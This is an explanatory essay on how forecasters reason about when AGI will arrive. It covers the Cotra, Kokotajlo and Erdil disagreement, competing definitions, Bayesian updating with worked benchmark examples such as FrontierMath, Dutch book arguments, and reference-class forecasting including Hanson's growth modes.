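# How people reason about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why the method matters for strategy

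## What is being predicted, and why the method is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Researchers, companies and governments all try to forecast when it will arrive. These forecasts, known in the field as timelines, usually spread probability over a range of years. Well-informed people looking at the same AI results give timelines that differ by decades.

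In 2023, three forecasters estimated how long it would be until AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, meaning he thought it as likely as not to happen by then. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch, gave a median of 40 years. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and had built an influential forecasting model, said 13. In a three-hour written dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to find out why the estimates differed.

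Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same method. Both asked how much computing power ("compute") it would take to train such a system and when somebody would have that much, and both assumed that better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. They disagreed about the inputs. Cotra thought language models were bad at learning new skills from a few examples and unreliable on strange inputs, so she expected to need more scale and more tinkering. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the flaws but thought engineers would get around them quickly. She gave his four-year scenario a 25% chance and he gave it 50%, a difference she described as one bit of evidence that one of them saw and the other didn't. (One bit is enough evidence to double the odds. Going from 25% to 50% triples them, from 1:3 to 1:1, so the difference is strictly about 1.6 bits.) Her point was that such a small difference arises easily and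 is very hard to argue about.

Most of the 27-year gap between Erdil's estimate of 40 years and Cotra's came from disagreement over how far to trust the compute-based kind of model, which neither of them could test. Erdil said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he fully accepted such a model. But he gave only even odds that he would look back in thirty years and find it had captured most of what mattered, and he considered even that generous for so uncertain a subject. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

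They also disagreed about how to allow for things going wrong. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil applied it as a multiplier, as he would to any forecast. Kokotajlo thought it applied to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps. He argued that nobody halves the slope of a steady exponential trend to be safe, and he was willing to add a few years at most.

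### Where the forecasters stand in late 2026

The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts has narrowed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought them together again in November 2026. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. His earlier estimate of forty years from 2023 pointed to 2063, so his forecast has moved much earlier, even allowing for the change of question. Kokotajlo's old median pointed to 2027, and he thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in that year. His forecasts were later for a time. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, reports that his median for the automation of coding alone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring.

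Cotra has joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the newest measurement of how much AI is speeding up its own development. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's reaction to her colleagues' work, which was that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, appears to have already crossed a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports the main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of past progress in one. Human researchers remain in control of the process and use the models mainly as assistants.

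That number is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would accept a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgement.

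Forecasters drew different conclusions in the weeks that followed. Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's, moved his median for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and the group named the METR report as its biggest single reason. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the same event in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complains that anyone surprised by the report should have changed their mind months earlier. Forecasters also disagree about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AIs improve AI so fast that they soon surpass every human expert. Three weeks after publication, Erdil gave only a 10 to 20% chance of one within three years, while Kokotajlo is above 50%. Erdil does not think the evidence supports high confidence that AIs working with a fixed stock of chips could keep the feedback going for long enough.

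### What counts as arrival

Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 are dates for different events. Forecasters constantly predict different events, which explains some of the apparent disagreement about timelines. The meaning of AGI has also changed. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularized the term after 2002, and Goertzel used it to mean a system with some self-understanding and autonomy as well as broad problem-solving ability. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* traces how later definitions shifted towards what can be measured, ending with a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly ties AGI to $100 billion in profits.

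The working definition, based on economically valuable work, is close to the one Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They disclose that language models drafted most of the review's prose, which the human authors then checked and revised. The table lists AGI alongside rival concepts and two narrower milestones that forecasters now use.

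| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In some surveys the bar is higher: machines outperform humans at every task |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can take over all human occupations |
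| Transformative AI | AI brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which forecasters often translate into tenfold faster economic growth |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding |

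HLMI has two meanings, one much more demanding than the other. Unlike the other terms, transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so a system that lacked many human abilities could qualify, while a human-level system that nobody used would not. The choice of definition greatly affects forecasts. In one large survey, AI researchers' median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than their median for HLMI.

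Timelines also depend on whether governments slow AI development, and forecasters don't always state what they assume about this. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Before that, its members had not thought much about which assumption to make, and some were assuming the opposite of what their published notes implied. A reader who takes such a date as an unconditional prediction will expect AGI too early if governments do act.

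Even forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may be predicting any of three events, which Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is capability, which exists as soon as one system has it, possibly only inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people use that capability in widespread products and workflows. Social change comes last, when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. AI could go faster, since software spreads almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

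The 2023 dialogue shows the trouble these gaps cause. Cotra said that 2023 had brought the useful products she had pictured for 2021, and she counted the delay as a reason for longer timelines. Kokotajlo thought it showed only that turning a capability into a product is slow, and he expected AI companies to use their own systems long before the wider economy did. Events since then favour him on that last point, because the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic are internal ones that the company has not released. Outsiders who watch only public products will see a capability some time after it exists.

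A more radical complaint is that AGI cannot have an arrival date because it isn't one thing. AI abilities are "jagged", meaning very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look easier. Sarma and colleagues describe a test of ten domains of human cognition in which GPT-4 reached 27% of a well-educated adult's profile and GPT-5 reached 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate for AGI to two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports this alongside problems he had listed that April, including that models do not keep learning from new experience and still make basic errors of logic. According to jasmi.news, a company will announce AGI, people will argue over whether it counts, and the world will look much as it did the day before, so nobody will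 be able to point to the day it arrived.

This dispute reflects a disagreement about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity on which any system can be ranked, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities with no common scale. Realists take steady improvement with scale as a sign of convergence on general intelligence, and treat the remaining failures as engineering problems. Pluralists interpret the same improvement as systems getting better at particular benchmarks. Pluralism has its own problem, since if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

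The complaint about definitions seriously weakens a forecast of a single date for "AGI", but it matters much less for a forecast of when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs, because one can apply that test even if a system's abilities are uneven. This jaggedness may also matter less if AI research is among the things the systems are good at. Cotra argued in 2023 that developers could train a system directly for AI research even if it was bad at transferring its skills to new fields. Kokotajlo now expects the remaining weaknesses to disappear once AI research is automated. That depends on the feedback loop that Erdil doubts, so the strength of the complaint depends partly on the dispute over evidence.

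### Why agreement on the question is not enough

In 2023 the three forecasters considered the same question and the same public evidence, but their estimates differed by as much as 36 years. Sarma and colleagues observe the same kind of disagreement among people with similar training who work in the same organisations.

People usually trust a forecasting method because of its record. Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions, so anyone can check their calibration by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance. AGI will arrive at most once, and no forecasts of it have resolved, so nobody's calibration can be checked this way. Older predictions whose dates have passed are of limited help, because people can disagree about whether they succeeded. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988, as Erdil recalled it at second hand, that AI would be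 comparable to the human brain by around 2010. Cotra thought Moravec was "looking super good" because he had tied progress to compute. Erdil replied that if AGI came in 2037, Moravec's estimate of the time needed would have been wrong by a factor of about two.

Intermediate predictions are easier to grade. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it had published earlier. By November, on its reading of METR's figures, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Results like these are some evidence of a forecaster's judgement. But deriving a date for AGI from them requires a model of everything in between, and people disagree about that model.

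A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability, like Cotra's 25%. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Someone who forecasts from base rates takes the outside view, while someone who reasons from the causal details of the case, such as the compute a training run needs, takes the inside view. The same person can switch between them within minutes. Cotra's model was an inside view, but when Erdil asked why the doubts that pushed her estimate past four years did not push it past twenty, she took the outside view and said there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes over 20 years than over 4.

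Object-level arguments are about chips, algorithms and what AI models can do. Meta-level arguments are about how to form beliefs about those things. Erdil used the word "meta" for his general distrust of arguments with wild conclusions. Kokotajlo thought this distrust was a poor guide to the truth compared with models and debate between people who hold different views, and no benchmark result could settle that disagreement.

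Each of them was reasoning within a frame, a set of assumptions about what counts as evidence for AGI's arrival and what can be predicted from it. People seldom state their frame. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* gives a simple example from 2025. As AI systems neared the top scores on one academic test after another, some observers concluded that little was left to master, while others concluded that the tests had only ever covered what is easy to measure.

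Most arguments about when AGI will arrive use one or more of seven frames. Bayesians assign a probability to each possible date and revise it as evidence comes in. Forecasters who rely on base rates look for past cases that resemble AGI and ask how often, or how quickly, those came about. Others extend measured trends, or model what causes them, to estimate when they will reach a level they take to be AGI. A fourth approach is to ask experts or practised forecasters and combine their answers. Some theorists reason from general claims about intelligence, as they did before there was much data. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper deny that anyone can predict the growth of knowledge, which would rule out predicting a date for AGI if building it requires new ideas. Finally, some planners look for decisions that would hold up whether AGI came in two years or in forty, instead of relying on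 a single probability.

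## Degrees of belief: the Bayesian frame

Cotra measured her disagreement with Kokotajlo in bits of evidence, a term used in Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians think a person can put a probability on any claim, including one about an event that has never happened, and that a simple rule governs how the probability should change as evidence comes in.

To use the rule, a forecaster lists the hypotheses, meaning the rival accounts of how things stand. She gives each a prior, which is the credence she holds before seeing the new evidence. When she observes something, she asks how probable that observation would have been if each hypothesis were true. For two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and an observation E, Bayes's theorem gives her new odds:

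P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H1) is the probability of the observation given that H1 is true. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by it. The proof starts from the probability that H1 and E are both true, which equals both P(H1) × P(E | H1) and P(E) × P(H1 | E). Setting these equal, doing the same for H2 and dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and gives the theorem.

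Let H1 be the hypothesis that current methods will reach AGI within ten years, and H2 the hypothesis that AGI needs a new idea. A forecaster gives H1 a credence of 20% and H2 a credence of 80%, so her prior odds are 1 to 4. Then AI systems master a hard benchmark. She thinks this had an 80% chance under H1 and a 40% chance under H2. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds become 2 to 4 and her credence in H1 rises to 33%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 imaginary worlds, H1 is true in 20, and AI systems master the benchmark in 16 of those. They also master it in 32 of the 80 worlds where H2 is true. H1 is therefore true in 16 of the 48 worlds that fit what she saw, or a third.

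A colleague with the same prior thinks the benchmark had an 88% chance of falling under H1 and an 80% chance under H2. His likelihood ratio is 1.1, so his credence in H1 rises only to about 22%. The two agree that the benchmark fell and on how hard it was, but they disagree about how likely it was to fall if AGI needs a new idea. Arguing about the benchmark will help only if it bears on that probability. *Rethinking the Scientific Method* (Hart and Franks, 2026) argues that scientists often end up in this position, accepting the same data but interpreting it through different theories of evidence without noticing.

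Many small ratios can together change a belief substantially. Ten observations with a ratio of 1.1 would take the colleague from 20% to 39%, provided they are independent. This means that once he knows which hypothesis is true, one result gives him no further reason to expect the next. If a single improvement in training lets models solve ten mathematics benchmarks, he should count the ten results as little more than one observation.

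### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

All this requires numbers to start from. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes the usual way of finding them on his blog, in Cold Takes' *Bayesian Mindset*. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The most you would pay for it and the least you would sell it for are the lower and upper ends of your credence. Karnofsky tried this on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030. He would not have paid $80 or sold for $20, so he put his credence somewhere between 20% and 80% and took 50% as a reasonable place to begin. (Some people would rather stop at the range.)

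Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used bets like these to argue that credences must follow the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a 40% credence that AGI will arrive by 2036 and a 70% credence that it won't. She should be willing to pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does and $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $110, and exactly one will pay out, so she loses $10 whatever happens. Gamblers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. If her credences added up to less than 100%, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her at her prices and make a certain profit.

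A similar argument supports the updating rule. Suppose the forecaster above, whose numbers commit her to a 33% credence in H1 if the benchmark falls, plans to jump to 50% instead. Beforehand, she will sell a bookmaker a ticket that pays $100 if H1 is true for about $33, with the sale cancelled if the benchmark survives. If the benchmark falls, she will buy an identical ticket back for $50. The tickets cancel out, and she is about $17 poorer. The bookmaker can then add a small bet with her on whether the benchmark falls, so that she loses a little even if it doesn't.

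A person can refuse to bet, but defenders of the argument reply that the bets only expose an existing inconsistency, since she has valued the same thing at two prices. This seems right, but the argument only supports coherence, and someone with a 2% credence in AGI by 2036 and someone with a 90% credence can both be coherent.

Nobody is fully coherent, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, explains one reason in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). Coherent credences have to respect every logical consequence of a person's beliefs, and no thinker with limited time can work them all out. Karnofsky accepts that real people probably break the rules constantly, but he doesn't think this is necessarily a big deal. He thinks the theorems describe an ideal that may be worth imitating.

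### How much the fall of FrontierMath Tier 4 should move anyone

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch. Its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each problem typically condenses some weeks of its author's research into one question with a checkable answer. The best model at launch scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, fourteen months after the launch. The model also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

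The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, which left 43. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, two of those are public and normally excluded, so Astra's score is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if no model could have scored on any of the 19 faulty problems, a score of 5% on the original set would have been only about 8% on the sound ones.

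Cheating is a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it. If the company had trained on the answers, a high score would be about as likely under either hypothesis and so would be almost no evidence about AGI. The best available check is on an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it scored 25% on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI held and 55% on those OpenAI had never seen. The difference was not statistically significant, but cheating would produce the opposite pattern. These accounts include no such comparison for Astra, though Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts.

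So the result is probably real, but how much it should move a person's credence in H1 is much less clear. The case for a large likelihood ratio is that research-level mathematics looked like the sort of thing that pattern-matching on old text could not do. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who thinks almost nobody is allowing for the possibility that models will do in every other discipline what they are doing in mathematics.

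Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives the main reason for a small likelihood ratio, which is that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. A developer can set a model many problems and reward it for each correct answer. This is harder to do for running a company or choosing which research question matters. Someone who thought AGI needed a new idea might therefore have expected AI to get good at mathematics early, even without that idea.

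I think, a Bayesian might say at this point, that H2 is really two hypotheses.

One version is that models cannot reason beyond what they have already seen. Another is that they cannot keep learning from experience, which is among the gaps Hassabis listed. Suppose the forecaster had given each version 40%, and thought the benchmark had a 10% chance of being beaten under the first and a 70% chance under the second. These average to the 40% she used for H2 as a whole, so H1 still rises from 20% to 33%. On these numbers, Astra's score is strong evidence against the first version, which drops from 40% to 8%, and mild evidence for the second, which rises from 40% to 58%.

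This also explains why people talk past each other about such results. A sceptic who never said which idea was missing can decide afterwards that it had nothing to do with mathematics. An enthusiast can just as easily claim that sceptics made a prediction that few of them made. Writing down the two likelihoods before the result arrives prevents both mistakes.

Surprise is a poor substitute for doing this. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. (Some of their doubt may have been about faulty problems, since Epoch had not yet corrected the set.) A trader with a 20% credence in H1 could have reached that 4% by thinking the score had a 4% chance under both hypotheses. The ratio would then be 1, so she should be very surprised by Astra but not change her credence. She could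 also have reached 4% by thinking the score had an 8% chance under H1 and a 3% chance under H2, in which case her credence in H1 should double to 40%.

Success on Epoch's next test is harder to dismiss as memorisation. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. 量子位 reports that Astra solved 2, and Mint reports that an internal OpenAI model has since solved several hundred other open problems. Results like these count heavily against the view that models can only repeat what they have seen. They are much weaker evidence about whether models can learn on the job, because a computer still checks the answers.

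### Using credences to choose priorities

For practical decisions, Karnofsky recommends turning an opinion into a prediction of something observable, giving it a probability, and putting a value on each outcome. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If travel insurance costs $10 and there is a 1% chance of using it to recover a $500 fare, its expected payout is $5, so it isn't worth the price.

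The same arithmetic applies to a funder who is unsure when AGI will arrive. One grant might do 4 units of good if H1 is true and none otherwise, while another does 1 unit either way. At a credence of 20% in H1, the first grant is worth 0.8 units, so the second is better, and it is still better at 22%. At 33%, the first is worth 1.33 units and is better. The forecaster and her colleague would therefore fund different grants after the same benchmark result, only because they disagree about the likelihood ratio.

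Karnofsky thinks the main attraction of stating beliefs as probabilities is that it separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Two funders who back different grants may expect AGI at different times, or they may care about different things, and ordinary debate often leaves it unclear which. Once they have given probabilities, other people can track how accurate their forecasts are. He also points to evidence that people become calibrated fairly quickly with training, although most start out badly overconfident.

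He would not use the full procedure for most decisions, because listing every outcome and value takes too long. It suits large, separate choices where one measure captures most of what is at stake and familiar rules of thumb are unreliable. His examples include the COVID-19 pandemic and much of government policy and philanthropy. Planning for AGI also involves large, separate choices where familiar rules of thumb are unreliable, but it is more doubtful that one measure captures most of what is at stake.

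He has substantial reservations. Some good reasons are hard to express as predictions, such as a hunch that a talented person will do something useful with support, or that an unusual management structure will go wrong in a way nobody can specify. People who insist on probabilities tend to underrate such reasons. They also produce what he calls modesty probabilities, giving an unlikely event a 1% or 10% chance only because going lower feels arrogant. If the event would be momentous, its probability multiplied by its value can outweigh every other consideration, even though there was no particular reason to expect the event.

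Karnofsky admits that the Bayesian approach has a limited track record. People who use it rarely apply Bayes's theorem explicitly. They hear some news, think about it, and state a new probability. The Dutch book argument supports coherent credences and correct updating, but it doesn't establish that an educated guess with a percentage attached will lead to better decisions than experience or good judgement.

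### Priors and missing hypotheses

Coherence allows almost any starting belief, so the starting point can determine the answer. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises this objection to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. One person can say 95% and another 50%, both can be coherent, and no observation would settle who is right. The essay concludes that such numbers describe the speaker's state of mind and have no real content about the world.

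The standard Bayesian reply is that shared evidence eventually outweighs differences in priors. If two forecasters start with credences of 20% and 2% in H1, ten independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 2 bring them to 99.6% and 95%. This convergence assumes that both accept the ratio of 2. With a ratio of 1.1, the same ten observations leave them at 39% and 5%. If they disagree about the ratios, more evidence can push them further apart. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because updating multiplies the prior.

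Forecasts of AGI are still easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because people will be around to see whether AGI arrived and can predict many intermediate results along the way. In the worked example, the forecaster implicitly gave the benchmark a 48% chance of being beaten (16 plus 32 worlds out of 100), while her colleague gave it 82%. Over many benchmarks, one of them will prove more accurate. Cosmos Institute accepts bets of this kind, and praises researchers who bet early that models would improve predictably with scale, because later results could have proved them wrong.

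But a good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't always establish what the results mean. The two ways of reaching 4% on FrontierMath would earn the same score whatever happened, yet one implies no change in the credence in H1 and the other implies doubling it. The objection is right that something in these forecasts goes uncorrected, and for AGI I think it is mostly the likelihood ratios.

Priors can also come from somewhere more solid than intuition, such as the number of years researchers have tried to build AGI without success.

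A worse problem is that the true hypothesis may not be on the list. H1 and H2 leave out the possibility that current methods are sufficient but will take twenty-five years, perhaps because chips or electricity run short. If we call this H3 and give it a prior of 10%, the priors for H1 and H2 become 18% and 72%, which keeps the odds between them at 1 to 4. A fallen benchmark is 80% likely under H3, the same as under H1. After updating, H1 is at 28% instead of 33%, and H3 is at 16%. H1 came out too high before because the evidence supported H3 equally well and H3 was not on the list. The original arithmetic was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the omission.

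Bayesians usually respond by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of", and reserving some probability for it. Erdil's doubts about compute-based models amounted to roughly this, and they had a large effect on his forecast. But nobody can say how probable a benchmark result would be under an unspecified hypothesis, so evidence cannot properly update the catch-all's probability.

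Solomonoff induction, an idealised method, is a complete solution in theory. It considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, so any computable truth is included from the start, but it would need unlimited computing power. Ngo thinks it is so unlike anything a real reasoner could do that it hardly counts as an ideal version of human thought.

### Theories that are only partly true

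Ngo's own objection is more fundamental. Bayesians give credences to propositions, which are either true or false, but he argues that the beliefs that matter most in science are models, which describe reality more or less well. Newton's mechanics is strictly false but much closer to the truth than Aristotle's, and a credence in "Newton's mechanics is true" doesn't reflect that.

He illustrates the problem with the shape of the Earth. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which would mean there are no mountains. Treating the sphere as a model avoids this problem, because we can say the model is good for astronomy and useless for choosing where to ski without calling it true or false.

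H1 and H2 have the same weakness, since neither is defined precisely. Suppose AGI arrives in 2034 from a language model with a new kind of memory. Some people would call the memory an improvement to current methods, and others would call it the missing idea. Both hypotheses would be partly true, so the forecaster's 33% would not have been a credence in a definite claim.

In the first comment on Ngo's post, the researcher John Wentworth argues that this confuses vagueness with degrees of truth. A word like "large" has several meanings, and context determines which one a speaker intends. On this view, a Bayesian can be uncertain about what a statement means as well as about the world, but the statement is still either true or false under each precise meaning. This handles the sphere example fairly well, since both statements about the Earth are acceptable on a loose reading and false on a strict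 one. It also works for AGI forecasts, as long as somebody specifies a milestone such as 99% of remote jobs.

It is a weaker answer to Ngo's second point, that most intellectual work consists of building models and Bayes's theorem applies only once those models exist. He writes that if every new PhD in fundamental physics had supplied even one bit of usable evidence about how to unite quantum theory with gravity, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. They haven't, because they lack a theory to test. He worries that talk of bits encourages people to hold confident views about superintelligence, a subject on which nobody has a sophisticated model. He also worries that a credence of 30% looks the same whether it comes from a rigorous model or from vague speculation.

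Ngo keeps the Bayesian frame as a special case that works when people already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true, and he thinks it is useful for bets and prediction markets. He also keeps induction, the practice of learning general truths from past cases, which Popper's followers reject. He admits that he has no replacement for the frame, since he cannot yet define a degree of truth, and without a definition there is no rule for combining or updating such degrees. A Bayesian can fairly answer that a funder who must choose between two grants this year still needs odds of some kind. The funder should trust those odds more when they concern a well-specified milestone than when they concern whether AGI needs a new idea, because the hard part of the latter question is working out what the idea might be.

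## Base rates and reference classes

A forecaster can take the outside view to get a prior that isn't a guess. She chooses a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and finds out how often they succeeded or how long they took. She then adjusts that figure if the new case differs in some way that matters. A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the details of the new case instead.

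The distinction grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied in the 1970s why people underestimate how long their own projects will take. They named this error the planning fallacy. Kahneman later described committing it himself, on a team that was writing a school textbook in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated their team slightly below average, so any adjustment should have made the forecast more pessimistic. The book took eight more years. The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't thought of them when he made his own estimate.

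In his essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, describes experiments with the same result. Researchers asked one group of people to plan where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a second group that made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so detailed planning only made the forecasts worse. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

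*The Outside View isn't magic* attributes the planning fallacy to planners' optimism and to gaps in their mental model of the project. People gradually fix their models when they face the same situation repeatedly, but their optimism tends to persist. This evidence applies most directly to people predicting their own work. Hassabis's estimate of two to three years for AGI is partly a forecast about his own company's project, so it deserves more suspicion on these grounds than an outsider's estimate does.

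### Which class AGI belongs to

Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters have no past cases to count, as they would if they were predicting when students will hand in an essay. They have to choose a class of things that are like AGI in some respect, and that choice largely determines the forecast.

A forecaster might choose as her reference class the ambitious goals that a scientific field set out to reach. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. A workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field in 1956, and 75 years after that is 2031. Including goals that failed would give a later date. If she instead chooses technologies that transformed work and society, there may have been only two in history, which to Davidson suggests a chance below 1 in 130 per year.

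Other reference classes give more extreme answers. One blogger grouped belief in a coming AI revolution with other beliefs that a new world is about to arrive, and said that such beliefs had come true 0% of the time. People who cite the record of failed AI predictions are using a similar class. Yudkowsky, replying to the blogger, said that if he had to reason this way, he would compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious.

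The logician John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that every person or event belongs to countless classes. A fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, runners and fifty-year-olds, and each has a different death rate. The rates are all correct, but they don't determine which one is this person's probability of dying within ten years. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works fairly well for an insurer with millions of records, but for AGI the narrowest class is empty and the next narrowest have two or three members.

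The best entrants in forecasting tournaments do well even though they also have to choose among many possible reference classes, so having a choice does not by itself make forecasts unreliable. But they mostly answer questions like whether a government will fall, which have dozens of close precedents.

### Hanson's jumps in economic growth

The economist Robin Hanson built a much broader reference class in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fits curves to estimates of total world output over two million years. In his preferred model, output has grown in three modes, each with a steady growth rate. It doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years once they farmed. Under industry, it should double every 6.3 years once the transition is complete. Each new mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the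 next jump is as large as an earlier one, the economy will start doubling every one to two and a half weeks.

The model is much less informative about when this will happen. Hanson assumed that a mode lasts until output has doubled about as many times as it did in some earlier mode. The doublings during hunting and farming put the next jump in 1976 or 1996, while those during the growth of animal brains, which he includes as an earlier mode, put it in 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. His other model, which adds four exponential curves, gives dates between 1963 and 2162.

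Hanson also tested what his models would have predicted in 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century. It actually grew 37-fold, and the model fell short mainly because it put the industrial transition in about 2060, forty years later than the full data indicate. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates, which limits its use for dating AGI. A jump in growth is also a different event from AGI, though Hanson mentions computers replacing most human labour as a possible cause. In May 2000 he thought it hard to avoid the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but in the December 2000 version of the paper he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

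Economic history may not contain separate jumps to count. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* treats the same history as one long acceleration, in which output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, then 600, then 200, and eventually 15 in the doubling that ended in 1975. Growth has since slowed, and doublings take 20 years or more. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the designer of another long-run growth model said the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add nothing to an informal argument.

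A weaker conclusion holds despite these problems. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, argues that growth has sped up enormously in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration. This is a reason not to put the probability of one near zero, but it doesn't indicate when one would happen. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that a forecaster who relies on one favourite reference class "claims to know too much", and recommends using several.

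### A base rate for something that has never happened

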